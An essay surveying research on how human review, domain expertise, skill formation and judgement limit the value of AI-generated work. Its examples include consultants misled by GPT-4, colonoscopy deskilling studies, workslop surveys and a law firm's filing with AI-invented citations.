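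Developers now more often get the context they need to review a change, perhaps because AI writes fuller descriptions. Many would also welcome the shift towards higher-level concerns if AI really had dealt with the small mistakes. Some interviewees described the shift that way, but others had made it because they no longer had time to read every line.

### Whether attention can grow

The argument that checking limits AI's value assumes that people's attention does not grow with the output. At the company in He and colleagues' study, total attention did grow, because the number of reviewers rose by half. But to keep commenting on 39% of pull requests, each reviewer would have had to comment on about twice as many as before.

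Better interfaces might provide some of that. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on a machine's wrong answers when they had to decide for themselves before seeing its recommendation. Explanations helped when they made the answer easy to check, but in other cases they increased over-reliance. But deciding first takes time, and an analyst who had to write a supplier brief before reading the model's version would save none. The experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests a less time-consuming change, which is to make an output as easy to reject as to accept.

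In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% said that AI had made their reviews better and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet those who used AI reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not, probably because people who are already overloaded are more likely to turn to it.

An organisation can also stop producing drafts that nobody needs. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a New York health system whose AI drafted a reply to every patient message, although 80% of the messages never received a response. The 75 health professionals in the study used 19.4% of the drafts, and the rest gave them more to look through.

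The best sign that training could help comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, whose participants caught nearly twice as many defects after seeing what they had missed. There was no comparison group, so practice may account for some of the improvement, and nobody tested whether it lasted. The participants improved by catching more errors per task, but a company whose output has tripled also needs reviewers to complete more tasks. Only 12% of the developers in Newman and colleagues' survey had used or seen training or dedicated sessions for sharing knowledge about review. More (41%) had seen teams ask authors to check their own work before submitting it, and developers chose this most often as one of the two most helpful changes.

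Hiring more reviewers is the simplest remedy, but how much it helps depends heavily on how skilled they are. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%. If each beginner had an independent chance of finding a defect, it would take five of them to do as well as one advanced programmer. It might take more, because beginners probably tend to miss the same defects. The experiment had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the true ratio could be quite different. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The supply of expert reviewers may also shrink as their load grows. Victoria University of Wellington's article describes experts burning out under the volume of AI-generated work, and warns that the junior colleagues who replace them may be more willing to trust it and sign it off quickly.

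## Who has the domain knowledge to check

More reviewers, with more time, help only if they would recognise an error. Suppose the supplier brief reports that sales grew by 5%, to $400 million, and that customers' unpaid bills at the end of the year rose from $60 million to $120 million. A capable engineer could confirm both figures in the accounts, but an accountant would immediately see a problem, because unpaid bills have doubled while sales have barely grown. Customers now owe the supplier more than three and a half months of sales, instead of less than two. They may have stopped paying on time, or the supplier may have recorded sales that it will never be paid for. Either would matter to a manufacturer worried that the supplier will run out of cash.

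Before AI, a writer who didn't understand the accounts would misuse a term or leave an obvious gap, and a reader could often spot this without knowing much accounting. A model rarely makes these mistakes, even when its conclusion is wrong, so the reader has to judge the conclusion itself.

### A consulting case built to defeat GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiment on professionals who receive fluent but wrong advice. The 2023 experiment randomly assigned 758 consultants at BCG to no AI, GPT-4 (then the most capable model available), or GPT-4 with a short course on writing prompts.

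About half of the consultants worked through 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, all part of developing and marketing a new shoe. Those with AI completed 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and wrote answers that graders scored about 32% higher.

The other 373 consultants had to advise a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. The researchers designed this case so that consultants would do well and GPT-4 would fail without a lot of guidance. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything needed, but interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer.

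| | Correct brand | Average time | Coherence of the advice, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and prompt course | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Across the two AI groups, consultants were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without AI. The graders who scored the advice for coherence did not know the correct answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate that wrong advice written with AI scored about 7 and right advice written without it about 6, so a chief executive who judged by the quality of the argument would have preferred the wrong advice.

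Most of their colleagues without AI solved the case, so most of the consultants with AI presumably knew enough to catch the error, but they relied on the model instead. Domain knowledge therefore makes a good check possible but does not guarantee one. Knowing more about AI did not protect them either. Those who took the prompt course did worst, though the difference between the two AI groups could be chance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice.

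The researchers chose the case so that one particular model would get it wrong, so the 19 points are not an estimate of how often AI misleads consultants. A model from late 2026 might well solve the case. But in tests with spreadsheets and documents, Artificial Analysis found that models still make similar mistakes.

### The "GenAI wall"

A later experiment compared people who knew a field with people who did not. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) reports on 78 employees of IG, a British online trading company. IG's web analysts write investment articles for its website, its marketing specialists do related work, and its software developers and data scientists do nothing like it. Everyone outlined and then wrote an article, some with the company's AI tools and some without. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026)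 gives the average grades of those who used AI.

| Occupation | People in the study, with or without AI | Outline, out of 5 | Article, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 12 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 26 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 40 | 4.05 | 3.42 |

With AI, the analysts, marketing specialists and technology specialists wrote equally good outlines. The marketing specialists' articles were also about as good as the analysts', but the technology specialists' articles scored about 13% lower. Vendraminelli and colleagues call the point where AI stops closing the gap a "GenAI wall".

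*Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026), which one of the researchers co-wrote, explains what happened. An outline follows a template, so a newcomer can tell whether a suggested one is reasonable, but writing the full article requires many small decisions about tone and emphasis. The technology specialists made these decisions as if they were writing technical documentation. They cut the model's "marketing spin", shortened articles below the length that search engines favour, and deleted the lines inviting readers to act. One data scientist admitted having "added random stuff" to make the text sound more like marketing.

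These edits made good drafts worse. Lijo's model of checking assumes that repairs are sound, but a reviewer from the wrong field may "correct" something that was right, so the organisation pays for a review that makes the product worse.

The study had only a dozen web analysts, and not all of them used AI. The grades measured clarity and writing skill, so they do not show whether outsiders would miss factual errors. A firm might accept the lower grade, since AI cut the average writing time across all groups from 87 minutes to 22. Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall to move as models improve.

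### Whether experts or novices gain more

Many experiments find that AI helps the least skilled workers most, which seems to suggest that domain knowledge is losing its value. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that, on the shoe tasks, consultants who scored in the lower half of a preliminary test improved by 31% and those in the upper half by 11%. Some of that difference may be chance, because people who do badly on one test tend to do better on the next. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) lists similar results from call centres, legal questions and writing. It also notes an exception among small businesses in Kenya, where advice from GPT-4 improved results for owners who were already doing well and worsened them for those who were not.

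The kind of work may explain the exception. A call-centre worker can often read out a good suggestion as it stands, but a business owner has to work out which advice suits the business. So novices can gain the most in output while remaining poor at checking it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, for example, beginners caught far fewer of a coding agent's hidden defects than advanced programmers.

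Other evidence suggests that AI can partly replace a knowledgeable colleague. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes an experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, in which individuals with AI did as well on product innovation problems as pairs of colleagues without it. The experiment tested how well people produced proposals and did not test whether they could find the faults in bad ones.

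Experts may also add little when the model is better than they are. Sánchez reports a trial in which physicians diagnosing written cases scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Despite their domain knowledge, the physicians would have scored higher on these cases by adopting the model's answers. An expert's check is valuable only where the expert can recognise the model's mistakes.

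### Whether AI can teach outsiders enough to check

The engineer reading the supplier's accounts could ask a model what an accountant would look for. Any good model would probably list unpaid bills within seconds, and the engineer would then know to compare them with sales. Much of what experts look for is in textbooks, and a model could help an outsider learn a lot of it for almost nothing. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to help people master a field faster by generating realistic practice.

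Asking for a checklist works best when the knowledge is general. No one can learn from a textbook that a particular supplier always collects late in December, or that its largest customer is in financial trouble. The engineer would also have to judge whether the model's explanation fitted the case, and might not have thought to ask.

People who use AI to do a job do not necessarily learn the field. Shen and Tamkin cite a study that described AI as an "exoskeleton" because consultants without technical training could do data science with it but lost most of that ability without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse in the final round. People who find puzzles hard may be more likely to ask, so the help may not have caused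 all the difference. But participants also asked more often when help cost less, which is a concern if tutoring is to be nearly free.

Motivated learners may fare better. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger evidence of AI use was associated with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among those who appeared on the rosters of elite contests, where AI is forbidden. The elite programmers may have used AI to supplement their practice while others used it to avoid practising, but the data cannot establish that.

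### How people become able to check

Accountants learn to notice unpaid bills partly by preparing many ordinary sets of accounts. Firms pay juniors to do such work because they need it done, and the training comes as a by-product. If a model does it more cheaply, the firm loses the by-product too. Catalini and colleagues call this the *Missing Junior Loop*. In their model, the stock of human experience, S, changes each year by

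δ · E^γ · (W + σP)^(1−γ) − dS.

Here E is the time people spend in education, W the time on routine work, and P the time on simulated practice. The factor σ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the simulation resembles real work. The exponent γ is the importance of theory relative to practice, δ sets the overall rate of learning, and d is the share of experience lost each year.

In the long run, gains and losses balance, and the stock settles at

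S = (δ/d) · E^γ · (W + σP)^(1−γ).

If theory and practice matter equally (γ = 0.5) and nobody uses simulations, cutting routine work by three quarters would eventually halve the stock of experience. Cutting all of it would eventually reduce the stock to zero, however long people spent in education. Simulations could make up for the lost work, but if they were half as realistic as real work, people would need two hours of simulation for every hour of work lost.

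The shortage would develop slowly. If a profession lost 5% of its experience a year and gained none, it would still have 60% after ten years. A firm that stopped hiring juniors could save money for years before it had trouble finding reviewers.

The equation leaves out what people learn by checking. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study improved after seeing what they had missed, so checking with quick feedback may build skill. If it does, the loss is smaller than the model predicts.

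Catalini and colleagues' other mechanism, the *Codifier's Curse*, affects existing experts. When the analyst removes the warehouse sale from the supplier's profit and records the reason, a later model can learn from the correction to look for one-off gains. In the theory, the knowledge available to machines grows partly in proportion to the time experts spend steering and checking them. Experts earn their premium by handling unusual cases, and each case they record makes similar ones less unusual. An expert who refuses gains little, because a competitor with similar knowledge will accept the money.

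It is less clear that this would leave organisations short of checkers. If a model learned to find every one-off gain, the manufacturer would need fewer people with that skill. A shortage would arise if experts' pay and prospects fell before machines could handle the remaining cases, and people therefore left the profession or never entered it.

There is little direct evidence for the Codifier's Curse, though the call-centre results partly fit it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that AI raised the productivity of less skilled agents and had a negligible effect on the most skilled, as one would expect if the tool passed on what good agents already knew. These results do not show that the good agents lost pay or work.

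### Learning a programming library with AI

Shen and Tamkin tested whether people learn less from a task when AI helps them. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which would write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

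The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. (Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without in its summary.) The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be chance. The score gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the task and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

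How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

| Use of AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Relied on AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
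| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The people who asked the AI for explanations or asked it about concepts scored about as well as those without AI, or better. This supports the case for AI tutoring, but the groups were tiny. People also chose their own approach, so better learners may have been more likely to ask these kinds of questions.

The experiment has clear limits as evidence for the Missing Junior Loop. It measured what people remembered minutes after a short task, not what they could do after years at work. The researchers also told everyone to work as fast as possible, which encourages handing the work to AI. More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, so this was not mainly a study of beginners. Average scores were lower with AI at every level of experience, so any effect may extend to experts who need to learn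 something new. Shen and Tamkin suspect that agents would reduce learning further, because people using them do not have to work out what to ask.

### Whether experts lose skills they already have

Colonoscopy offers a way to measure whether experts' skills fade. Doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the procedure. A 2025 Polish study compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after they began using it routinely. Sánchez reports that the share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the cause was a loss of skill, the doctors had started missing about a fifth of the cases they would once have caught.

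A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
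|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. They seem to have kept some of the gain afterwards, but their patients had also changed, with more symptomatic cases and less inflammatory bowel disease. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for such differences, almost none of the gain remained. The Polish study also compared one period with another, so a change in patients could have produced some of the apparent loss there too. Sánchez treats the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing.

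Pedersen and colleagues estimate that experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times their odds before, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish fall corresponds to a ratio of 0.73, just below that interval. The Norwegian data are evidence against a loss as large as the Polish one, but they don't rule out a smaller loss, and the two studies counted different growths. No doctor in the trial performed more than 312 colonoscopies with AI, and longer use might have a greater effect.

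Early training with AI may help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though the study covered only six doctors. An AI that marks a polyp shows the trainee where to look, but one that writes a whole program may leave the trainee little to practise.

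### Junior hiring

The Missing Junior Loop also depends on firms giving less work to juniors. Catalini and colleagues cite research on US payroll records by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and others. By mid-2025, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, after adjustment for changes that affected a whole firm.

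That adjustment does not rule out every other cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. A firm that responded mainly by hiring fewer junior programmers would produce the same pattern even if AI had no effect on its hiring.

Even if AI caused the whole decline, its effect on the supply of checkers would depend on what the remaining juniors learn. If 13% fewer people entered a profession and each learned as much as before, it would eventually have about 13% fewer experts. The loss would be much greater if the juniors who were hired spent their time passing on code or accounts they didn't understand. Payroll records cannot show which is happening. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that this gap in the evidence is general, because experiments can measure learning only on a small scale,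 while large datasets record how people use AI but not what they learn. It does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

Time is another obstacle. Someone who started work at 22 when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 is now about 26, and in many professions would not yet be signing off other people's work.

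## Judgement about what to ask for and what to accept

A manufacturer asks an AI model which of its products loses money, and learns that one of its pumps loses $1 million a year. The figures are all correct. The pump brings in $10 million, costs $8 million to make, and is assigned a $3 million share of the rent and head-office salaries. But the manufacturer would pay that $3 million whether it made the pump or not. If it dropped the pump, it would lose $10 million of sales and save only $8 million, leaving it $2 million a year worse off. The managers should have asked how profit would change without the pump.

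A reviewer who knew why the managers wanted the report might have caught this. But somebody first has to decide what the report is for. The managers choose a problem when they decide to look for products to drop instead of asking why the pump costs so much to make. They state what they want when they turn the problem into a request, though *The Novelty Bottleneck* points out that in exploratory work people may discover what they want only by seeing results. They weigh outcomes when they compare the lost $2 million with what the pump's engineers could do elsewhere. Finally, someone with the authority to close the production line decides whether to do so.

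### Prediction and judgement

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) splits a decision into two parts. Prediction estimates the state of the world, and judgement works out the payoff from each possible action in each state. The decision-maker then picks the action with the highest expected payoff. For example, a bank will refuse a card payment it knows is fraudulent. If it is unsure, it also needs to know how much it would lose by approving a fraud and by turning away an honest customer.

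Two firms can therefore be right to act differently on the same forecast, such as a model's estimate that a new pump has a 40% chance of selling well.

| | Established manufacturer | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if the pump sells well | $10 million | $10 million |
| Loss if it fails | $8 million, mostly from damage to its name | $3 million |
| Average result of launching | −$0.8 million | +$2.2 million |
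| Better choice | Don't launch | Launch |

The manufacturer should launch only if the chance of success is above 44%, while 23% is enough for the start-up. A perfect forecast would remove this difference, because both firms would launch if success were certain and hold back if failure were. Better prediction can therefore make this kind of judgement matter less.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that AI often makes judgement matter more, because a firm may know which outcome is coming but not what that outcome would be worth to it. As a numerical illustration of their model, a firm could choose between a safe product, which earns $6 million whatever the market does, and a risky one. There are two equally likely market conditions. In each, the risky product is worth either $10 million or nothing, and both values are equally likely until somebody works out which is right.

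| Average payoff | No forecast | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Without judgement | $6 million | $6 million |
| With judgement | $7 million | $8 million |

Without judgement, the risky product is worth $5 million on average in either condition, so the firm chooses the safe option and the forecast is useless. With judgement but no forecast, the firm chooses the risky product only when it is worth $10 million in both conditions, which happens a quarter of the time. With both judgement and a forecast, it chooses the risky product half the time. The forecast therefore doubles the value of judgement, from $1 million to $2 million.

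These figures leave out the time that judgement takes. In the full model, better forecasts stop raising the value of faster judgement once judgement is very quick. This is because a firm with a forecast judges only one condition, while a firm without one may have to judge both and so gains twice from judging faster. The model also assumes that only people can judge. In 2019 Agrawal and colleagues could reasonably say that an AI had no way to work out payoffs that depend on what people want, but the present dispute is largely about that assumption.

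### Spotting opportunities and knowing payoffs

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, a later paper by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), divides judgement into *opportunity judgement*, the ability to see where something could be improved, and *payoff judgement*, the ability to know which action to take in a given state.

Their simplest example is a designer who improves a product in rounds. In each round the designer spots a possible improvement with probability γ and gains M from making it, and the work ends when no improvement comes to mind. The expected value of the whole process is

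γM / (1 − γ).

A tool that adds $1,000 to the gain from each improvement is worth $1,000 to a designer whose opportunity judgement, γ, is 0.5 and $4,000 to one whose γ is 0.8. Better opportunity judgement always raises the value of the tool in this model, but that result assumes the tool does not change γ. An AI model that suggested good improvements could bring both designers up to 0.8, which would remove the better designer's advantage.

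Payoff judgement, such as the ability to recognise a good draft, only sometimes raises the tool's value, because people with a good tool put in less effort. A writer who uses AI may put in so much less effort that the draft is no more likely to be good than it would have been without AI. The ability to recognise a good draft is then worth no more than it was without AI.

There is little direct evidence for the split between execution and judgement. Agrawal and colleagues cite an experiment at a university debating competition, in which an AI tool made weaker debaters clearer and helped stronger ones with credibility and refutation. They interpret clarity as execution and credibility and refutation as judgement, but the experiment did not measure execution and judgement separately.

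### The claim that checking will outlast judgement

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that full automation may become less likely as tools improve, because automating a decision means fixing the judgement in advance, while flexible human judgement keeps gaining value. Catalini and colleagues think people's advantage in judgement is temporary. In their view, agents can already find opportunities by searching combinations of known ideas, and will soon work out the best action in each situation by simulating the outcomes. They also think that whatever people still do better can be automated once somebody finds a way to measure the results.

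One argument that human checking will remain necessary is that a manager may recognise a good product plan on sight but be unable to write down what makes it good. In that case, no contract or metric can replace the manager's own review. A manager can review one agent's work this way, but not the work of a hundred agents at once.

A weakness of this argument is that part of what Catalini and colleagues reserve for people as verification is actually judgement. Recognising a good plan by standards that nobody can write down is very close to what Agrawal and colleagues call payoff judgement. Catalini and colleagues also rely on people to settle conflicts between values that no objective function captures. MIT Sloan reports that Catalini advises workers to move towards directing AI, exercising judgement and taking responsibility.

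In *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, Hill (2026) argues that such accounts seem to conflict because they use one word for several activities. He separates prediction, evaluation (how something performs against a criterion), organisational judgement (which considerations matter and what to conclude from them) and authorisation (whether those considerations are enough to commit the organisation). The cost of one can fall while the cost of another stays high. For example, a model could test every proposed investment against a required rate of return at almost no cost, but the firm would still have to decide whether that rate was the right test. The paper is conceptual and has no data, and Hill does not assume that people will always set the criteria.

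The claim that agents are acquiring judgement is therefore most plausible when judgement means finding opportunities and predicting the consequences of actions, and less plausible when it means deciding which consequences are desirable.

### Preferences, accountability and authority

Some of what goes into a decision, such as the manufacturer's attitude to risk, does not seem to be an ability. A model might predict that attitude better than the directors could describe it. But the prediction would be right only because the owners have that attitude, and it would become wrong if they changed their minds.

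*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) points out that a customer who can verify an output may still be unable to pass on responsibility for it. For example, a lawyer answers for a court filing even if every citation is correct. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) adds that people with delegated power behave well partly because they suffer if they misuse it, whereas the consequences of an AI system's actions fall on others. For public bodies, *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that all responsibility should rest with people who have both real discretion and a reason to fear punishment.

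These are good reasons to expect a person at the end of the process, but they do not show that the person's judgement will limit how much the organisation gets done. A director can sign fifty approvals in an hour. Hill's earlier paper, *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), says that a signature is not enough, because whoever authorises an action must be able to see the relevant uncertainty and to change or refuse the action. That takes time, but much of that time is spent checking whether to believe the recommendation. The defenders of human authority therefore largely agree with Catalini and colleagues, who also expect people to check what agents do and take responsibility for it.

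*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) accepts that accountability matters under present arrangements but notes that future institutions may assign responsibility differently. For instance, a company's owners could let a model approve any purchase below a set amount.

### A product launch

The forecast in a launch decision looks increasingly like work for a model. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) used 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, so neither people nor models could know the results. Each model compared every pair of projects, in both orders, and predicted which would raise more. The researchers gave 346 managers the same kind of comparison and the same information, and had three investors with MBAs rank the projects without using technology.

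The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79% of the pairs in the right order, compared with about 60% for the best human forecaster and 50% expected from guessing. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.74 for that model and ranged from 0.04 to 0.45 for the human evaluators. Combining people's forecasts with the models' did not beat the best model alone. Three investors are too few to represent their profession, and the managers came from an online panel, not from firms that launch such products. Still, these results, from 2025 models, give little reason to think that experienced people add much to a forecast of this kind.

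If picking winners is judgement, as many managers would say, the study supports Catalini and colleagues. Agrawal and colleagues would call it prediction. The researchers chose the projects and the measure of success, so no model had to think of a product or decide whether money raised was the right aim. Even with the winning model, the manufacturer in the first table would have needed to know that a failure would cost it $8 million. A model could also help to estimate that figure from how customers reacted to earlier failures, but the owners would have to decide how large a loss they were prepared to risk.

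### A treatment choice

Agrawal and colleagues use medicine to explain payoff judgement. In their model, a physician can identify a treatment for the diagnosed condition with probability α. Leaving aside the physician's effort, the expected benefit is

α × [p × (benefit of treating correctly) − (1 − p) × (harm of treating wrongly)],

where p is the chance that the diagnosis is right. An AI that raises p is worth twice as much to a physician with an α of 1 as to one with an α of 0.5. But knowing which treatments exist is an ability, and a model can have it. If that were all there was to payoff judgement, Catalini and colleagues would probably be right that it will not stay with people.

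The 2019 paper has an example that leaves more to decide. A scan suggests that a mass in a patient's liver has about a two-thirds chance of being benign and a one-third chance of being malignant. Whether to operate to find out depends on the payoffs in each case. Working these out takes more prediction, such as how likely the operation is to injure this patient. It also depends on how the patient feels about months of uncertainty compared with a painful procedure, so two patients with identical scans may reasonably choose differently. A model could be used to draw out these preferences, perhaps more thoroughly than a hurried doctor would, but they have to come from the patient.

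The trial in which GPT-4 did better than physicians on written cases tested only diagnosis, so it is weak evidence of how well models help patients who are unsure what they want. Such help is also hard to check, because if a patient with a mass declines an operation and stays well, nobody may ever learn whether the mass was malignant.

### A research agenda

Research is the most direct test of opportunity judgement, because researchers have to find their own problems. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the literature of four fields of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. It then compared the proposals with the papers people in those fields published in 2026. Another model judged whether a proposal and a paper had the same problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution, giving more weight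 to the features that papers seldom share.

The agents' proposals matched the human papers' ideas only 18% as well as the human papers matched one another. For the literature they cited, the figure was 26%. Generating more proposals and giving the agents more information about the field did little to close the gap. The agents were much better at finding the problems people went on to study than the concrete approaches people took. This does not fit well with the common expectation that people will choose the problems and leave the methods to machines.

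Resemblance to human work is a questionable measure of good judgement. A good proposal that nobody else thought of would score nothing, and people writing in August 2026 could respond to papers from that spring, which the agents never saw. The models included small or cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025, scored more than twice as high on ideas in machine learning systems as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from July 2026, so the score may reward conventional ideas more than good ones. Zhong and colleagues tried to rule this out by asking experts to rate AI proposals and human papers without telling them which were which. The AI proposals fell furthest behind the papers on expected success, and those that matched no human paper were rated lowest.

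But experts are not very good at predicting success. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether a system could pick which of two research ideas had done better on a set of benchmarks, using ideas whose results were already published. The system was built on GPT-4.1, with extra training and a tool for searching papers. On language-processing research it was right 64.4% of the time and beat human experts by a large margin. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that with suitable training, even models small enough to run on one good graphics card could outdo frontier models at such comparisons. Models may therefore be better at choosing between research ideas than at producing good ones, and the choosing part of a research director's job seems open to automation.

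In both of these studies, the researchers supplied the goal and the benchmark. A laboratory choosing between making its models cheaper and making them safer cannot decide by comparing the two projects' expected scores, because they would need different benchmarks. Someone has to decide how much safety is worth, and it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

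## Who pays when output goes unchecked

People use a great deal of AI output without checking it, and they are often right to, even if an organisation gains only from output it can rely on. An employee who asks a model for ten possible names for a new pump can see at once which ones are bad, loses a minute reading them, and can change the choice next week. Frey's Social Europe article gives a larger example from customer support, where an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% on average. Frey thinks it helped that the tasks were standardised and the answers easy to evaluate.

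Skipping the check is sensible when mistakes do little harm and are easy to see and undo. The mistake in the supplier brief was hidden in a note, and the manufacturer might never have recovered the advance.

It also matters who suffers from the mistake. Suppose an analyst could check a market summary in 30 minutes but sends it unread to twelve managers. If each manager spends ten minutes puzzling over a wrong figure, the firm loses two hours of the managers' time to save half an hour of the analyst's, while the analyst appears more productive.

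A firm can sometimes save time by passing on unchecked work, for example when the head of finance can find errors in five minutes that the analyst would need an hour to find. But the head of finance has to know that nobody has checked the work yet.

*AI Debt* (2026), a conceptual paper, compares unchecked output to a loan that one person takes out and another often has to repay. The sender saves time, while colleagues, clients, teachers or judges have to correct the output. Lijo's break-even defect cost would include that extra work, but the sender has little reason to calculate it.

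Clients can sometimes recover part of the cost, but they have no reason to ask for a refund if they never notice the errors. Deloitte agreed to give the Australian government a partial refund on a 440,000-dollar report that contained several errors, after admitting that it had used generative AI to help produce the report (Willison, 2025).

### Workslop

The best-known evidence on these costs inside firms comes from two surveys of full-time desk workers in the United States, by BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab. They use *workslop* to mean AI-generated work that "looks good, but lacks substance" (BetterUp, *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*). The 2025 figures below come from BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, and the 2026 figures from Osmonbekov's *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work for everyone* (2026).

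| | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 1,150 | 962 |
| Said they had received workslop | 40% (in the past month) | 38% |
| Admitted sending it | 53% | 52.7% |
| Time lost by recipients | 1 hour 56 minutes per incident | 3.4 hours per month |

The researchers used the time lost and the salaries people reported to estimate the cost in 2025 at $186 a month for each affected employee. If 40% of a firm's 10,000 employees are affected, that comes to about $9 million a year.

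Most of this cost may not be due to AI. According to AB magazine's *Stop the workslop*, recipients spent nearly two hours on each incident, only about 20 minutes more than they would have spent if the sender had not used AI. Counting only those 20 minutes would cut the $186 to about $32, and the $9 million to about $1.5 million. Even the 20 minutes is uncertain, because recipients were estimating how long they would have spent on a version of the work they never saw.

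Osmonbekov describes the 3.4 hours in 2026 as an increase from two hours, but the 3.4 hours are per month and the two hours are per incident. The $186 a month in 2025 already represented more than 3.4 hours, unless the people affected earned more than about $55 an hour. The surveys therefore give little reason to think the problem has grown.

BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the result. Entrepreneur's *AI-Generated Workslop Is a $9 Million Productivity Problem, Say Stanford Researchers* describes it as an AI coaching platform, and firms are more likely to buy coaching if they believe their staff use AI badly. The answers may still be accurate, but nobody timed the recipients or examined the work they complained about.

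Fortune (2025) reports that just under half of workslop passed between colleagues at the same level, while 18% of respondents had received it from people who reported to them and 16% from managers or others above them. A manager can send a bad report back, but a junior employee may have to make sense of whatever the manager sends. Workslop also hurts the sender's reputation. In the 2026 survey, recipients thought senders less competent, and 36% wanted to avoid working with them again.

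A firm can weaken even that deterrent by rewarding people for using AI. In 2025 Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told employees that using AI was "a baseline expectation". In September 2026 he complained on a podcast that they were tossing "slop grenades" at each other, meaning emails and code that the sender had not really read and that colleagues then had to review. This is one executive's impression, but it fits the survey's finding that people sent more workslop where their organisation encouraged AI use.

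Records of actual work are scarcer, but they don't rely on anyone's memory. At the software company that set out to double its pull requests, each reviewer had about twice as many to handle, which shows that work moved from authors to reviewers. Those records don't show how much of the code was bad. Courts keep better records of mistakes, and lawyers who find an opponent's errors can claim the cost of finding them.

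### False citations in court

On 9 April 2026, the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings, with citations that its AI had invented and its review had missed. According to Legal Cheek, opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist.

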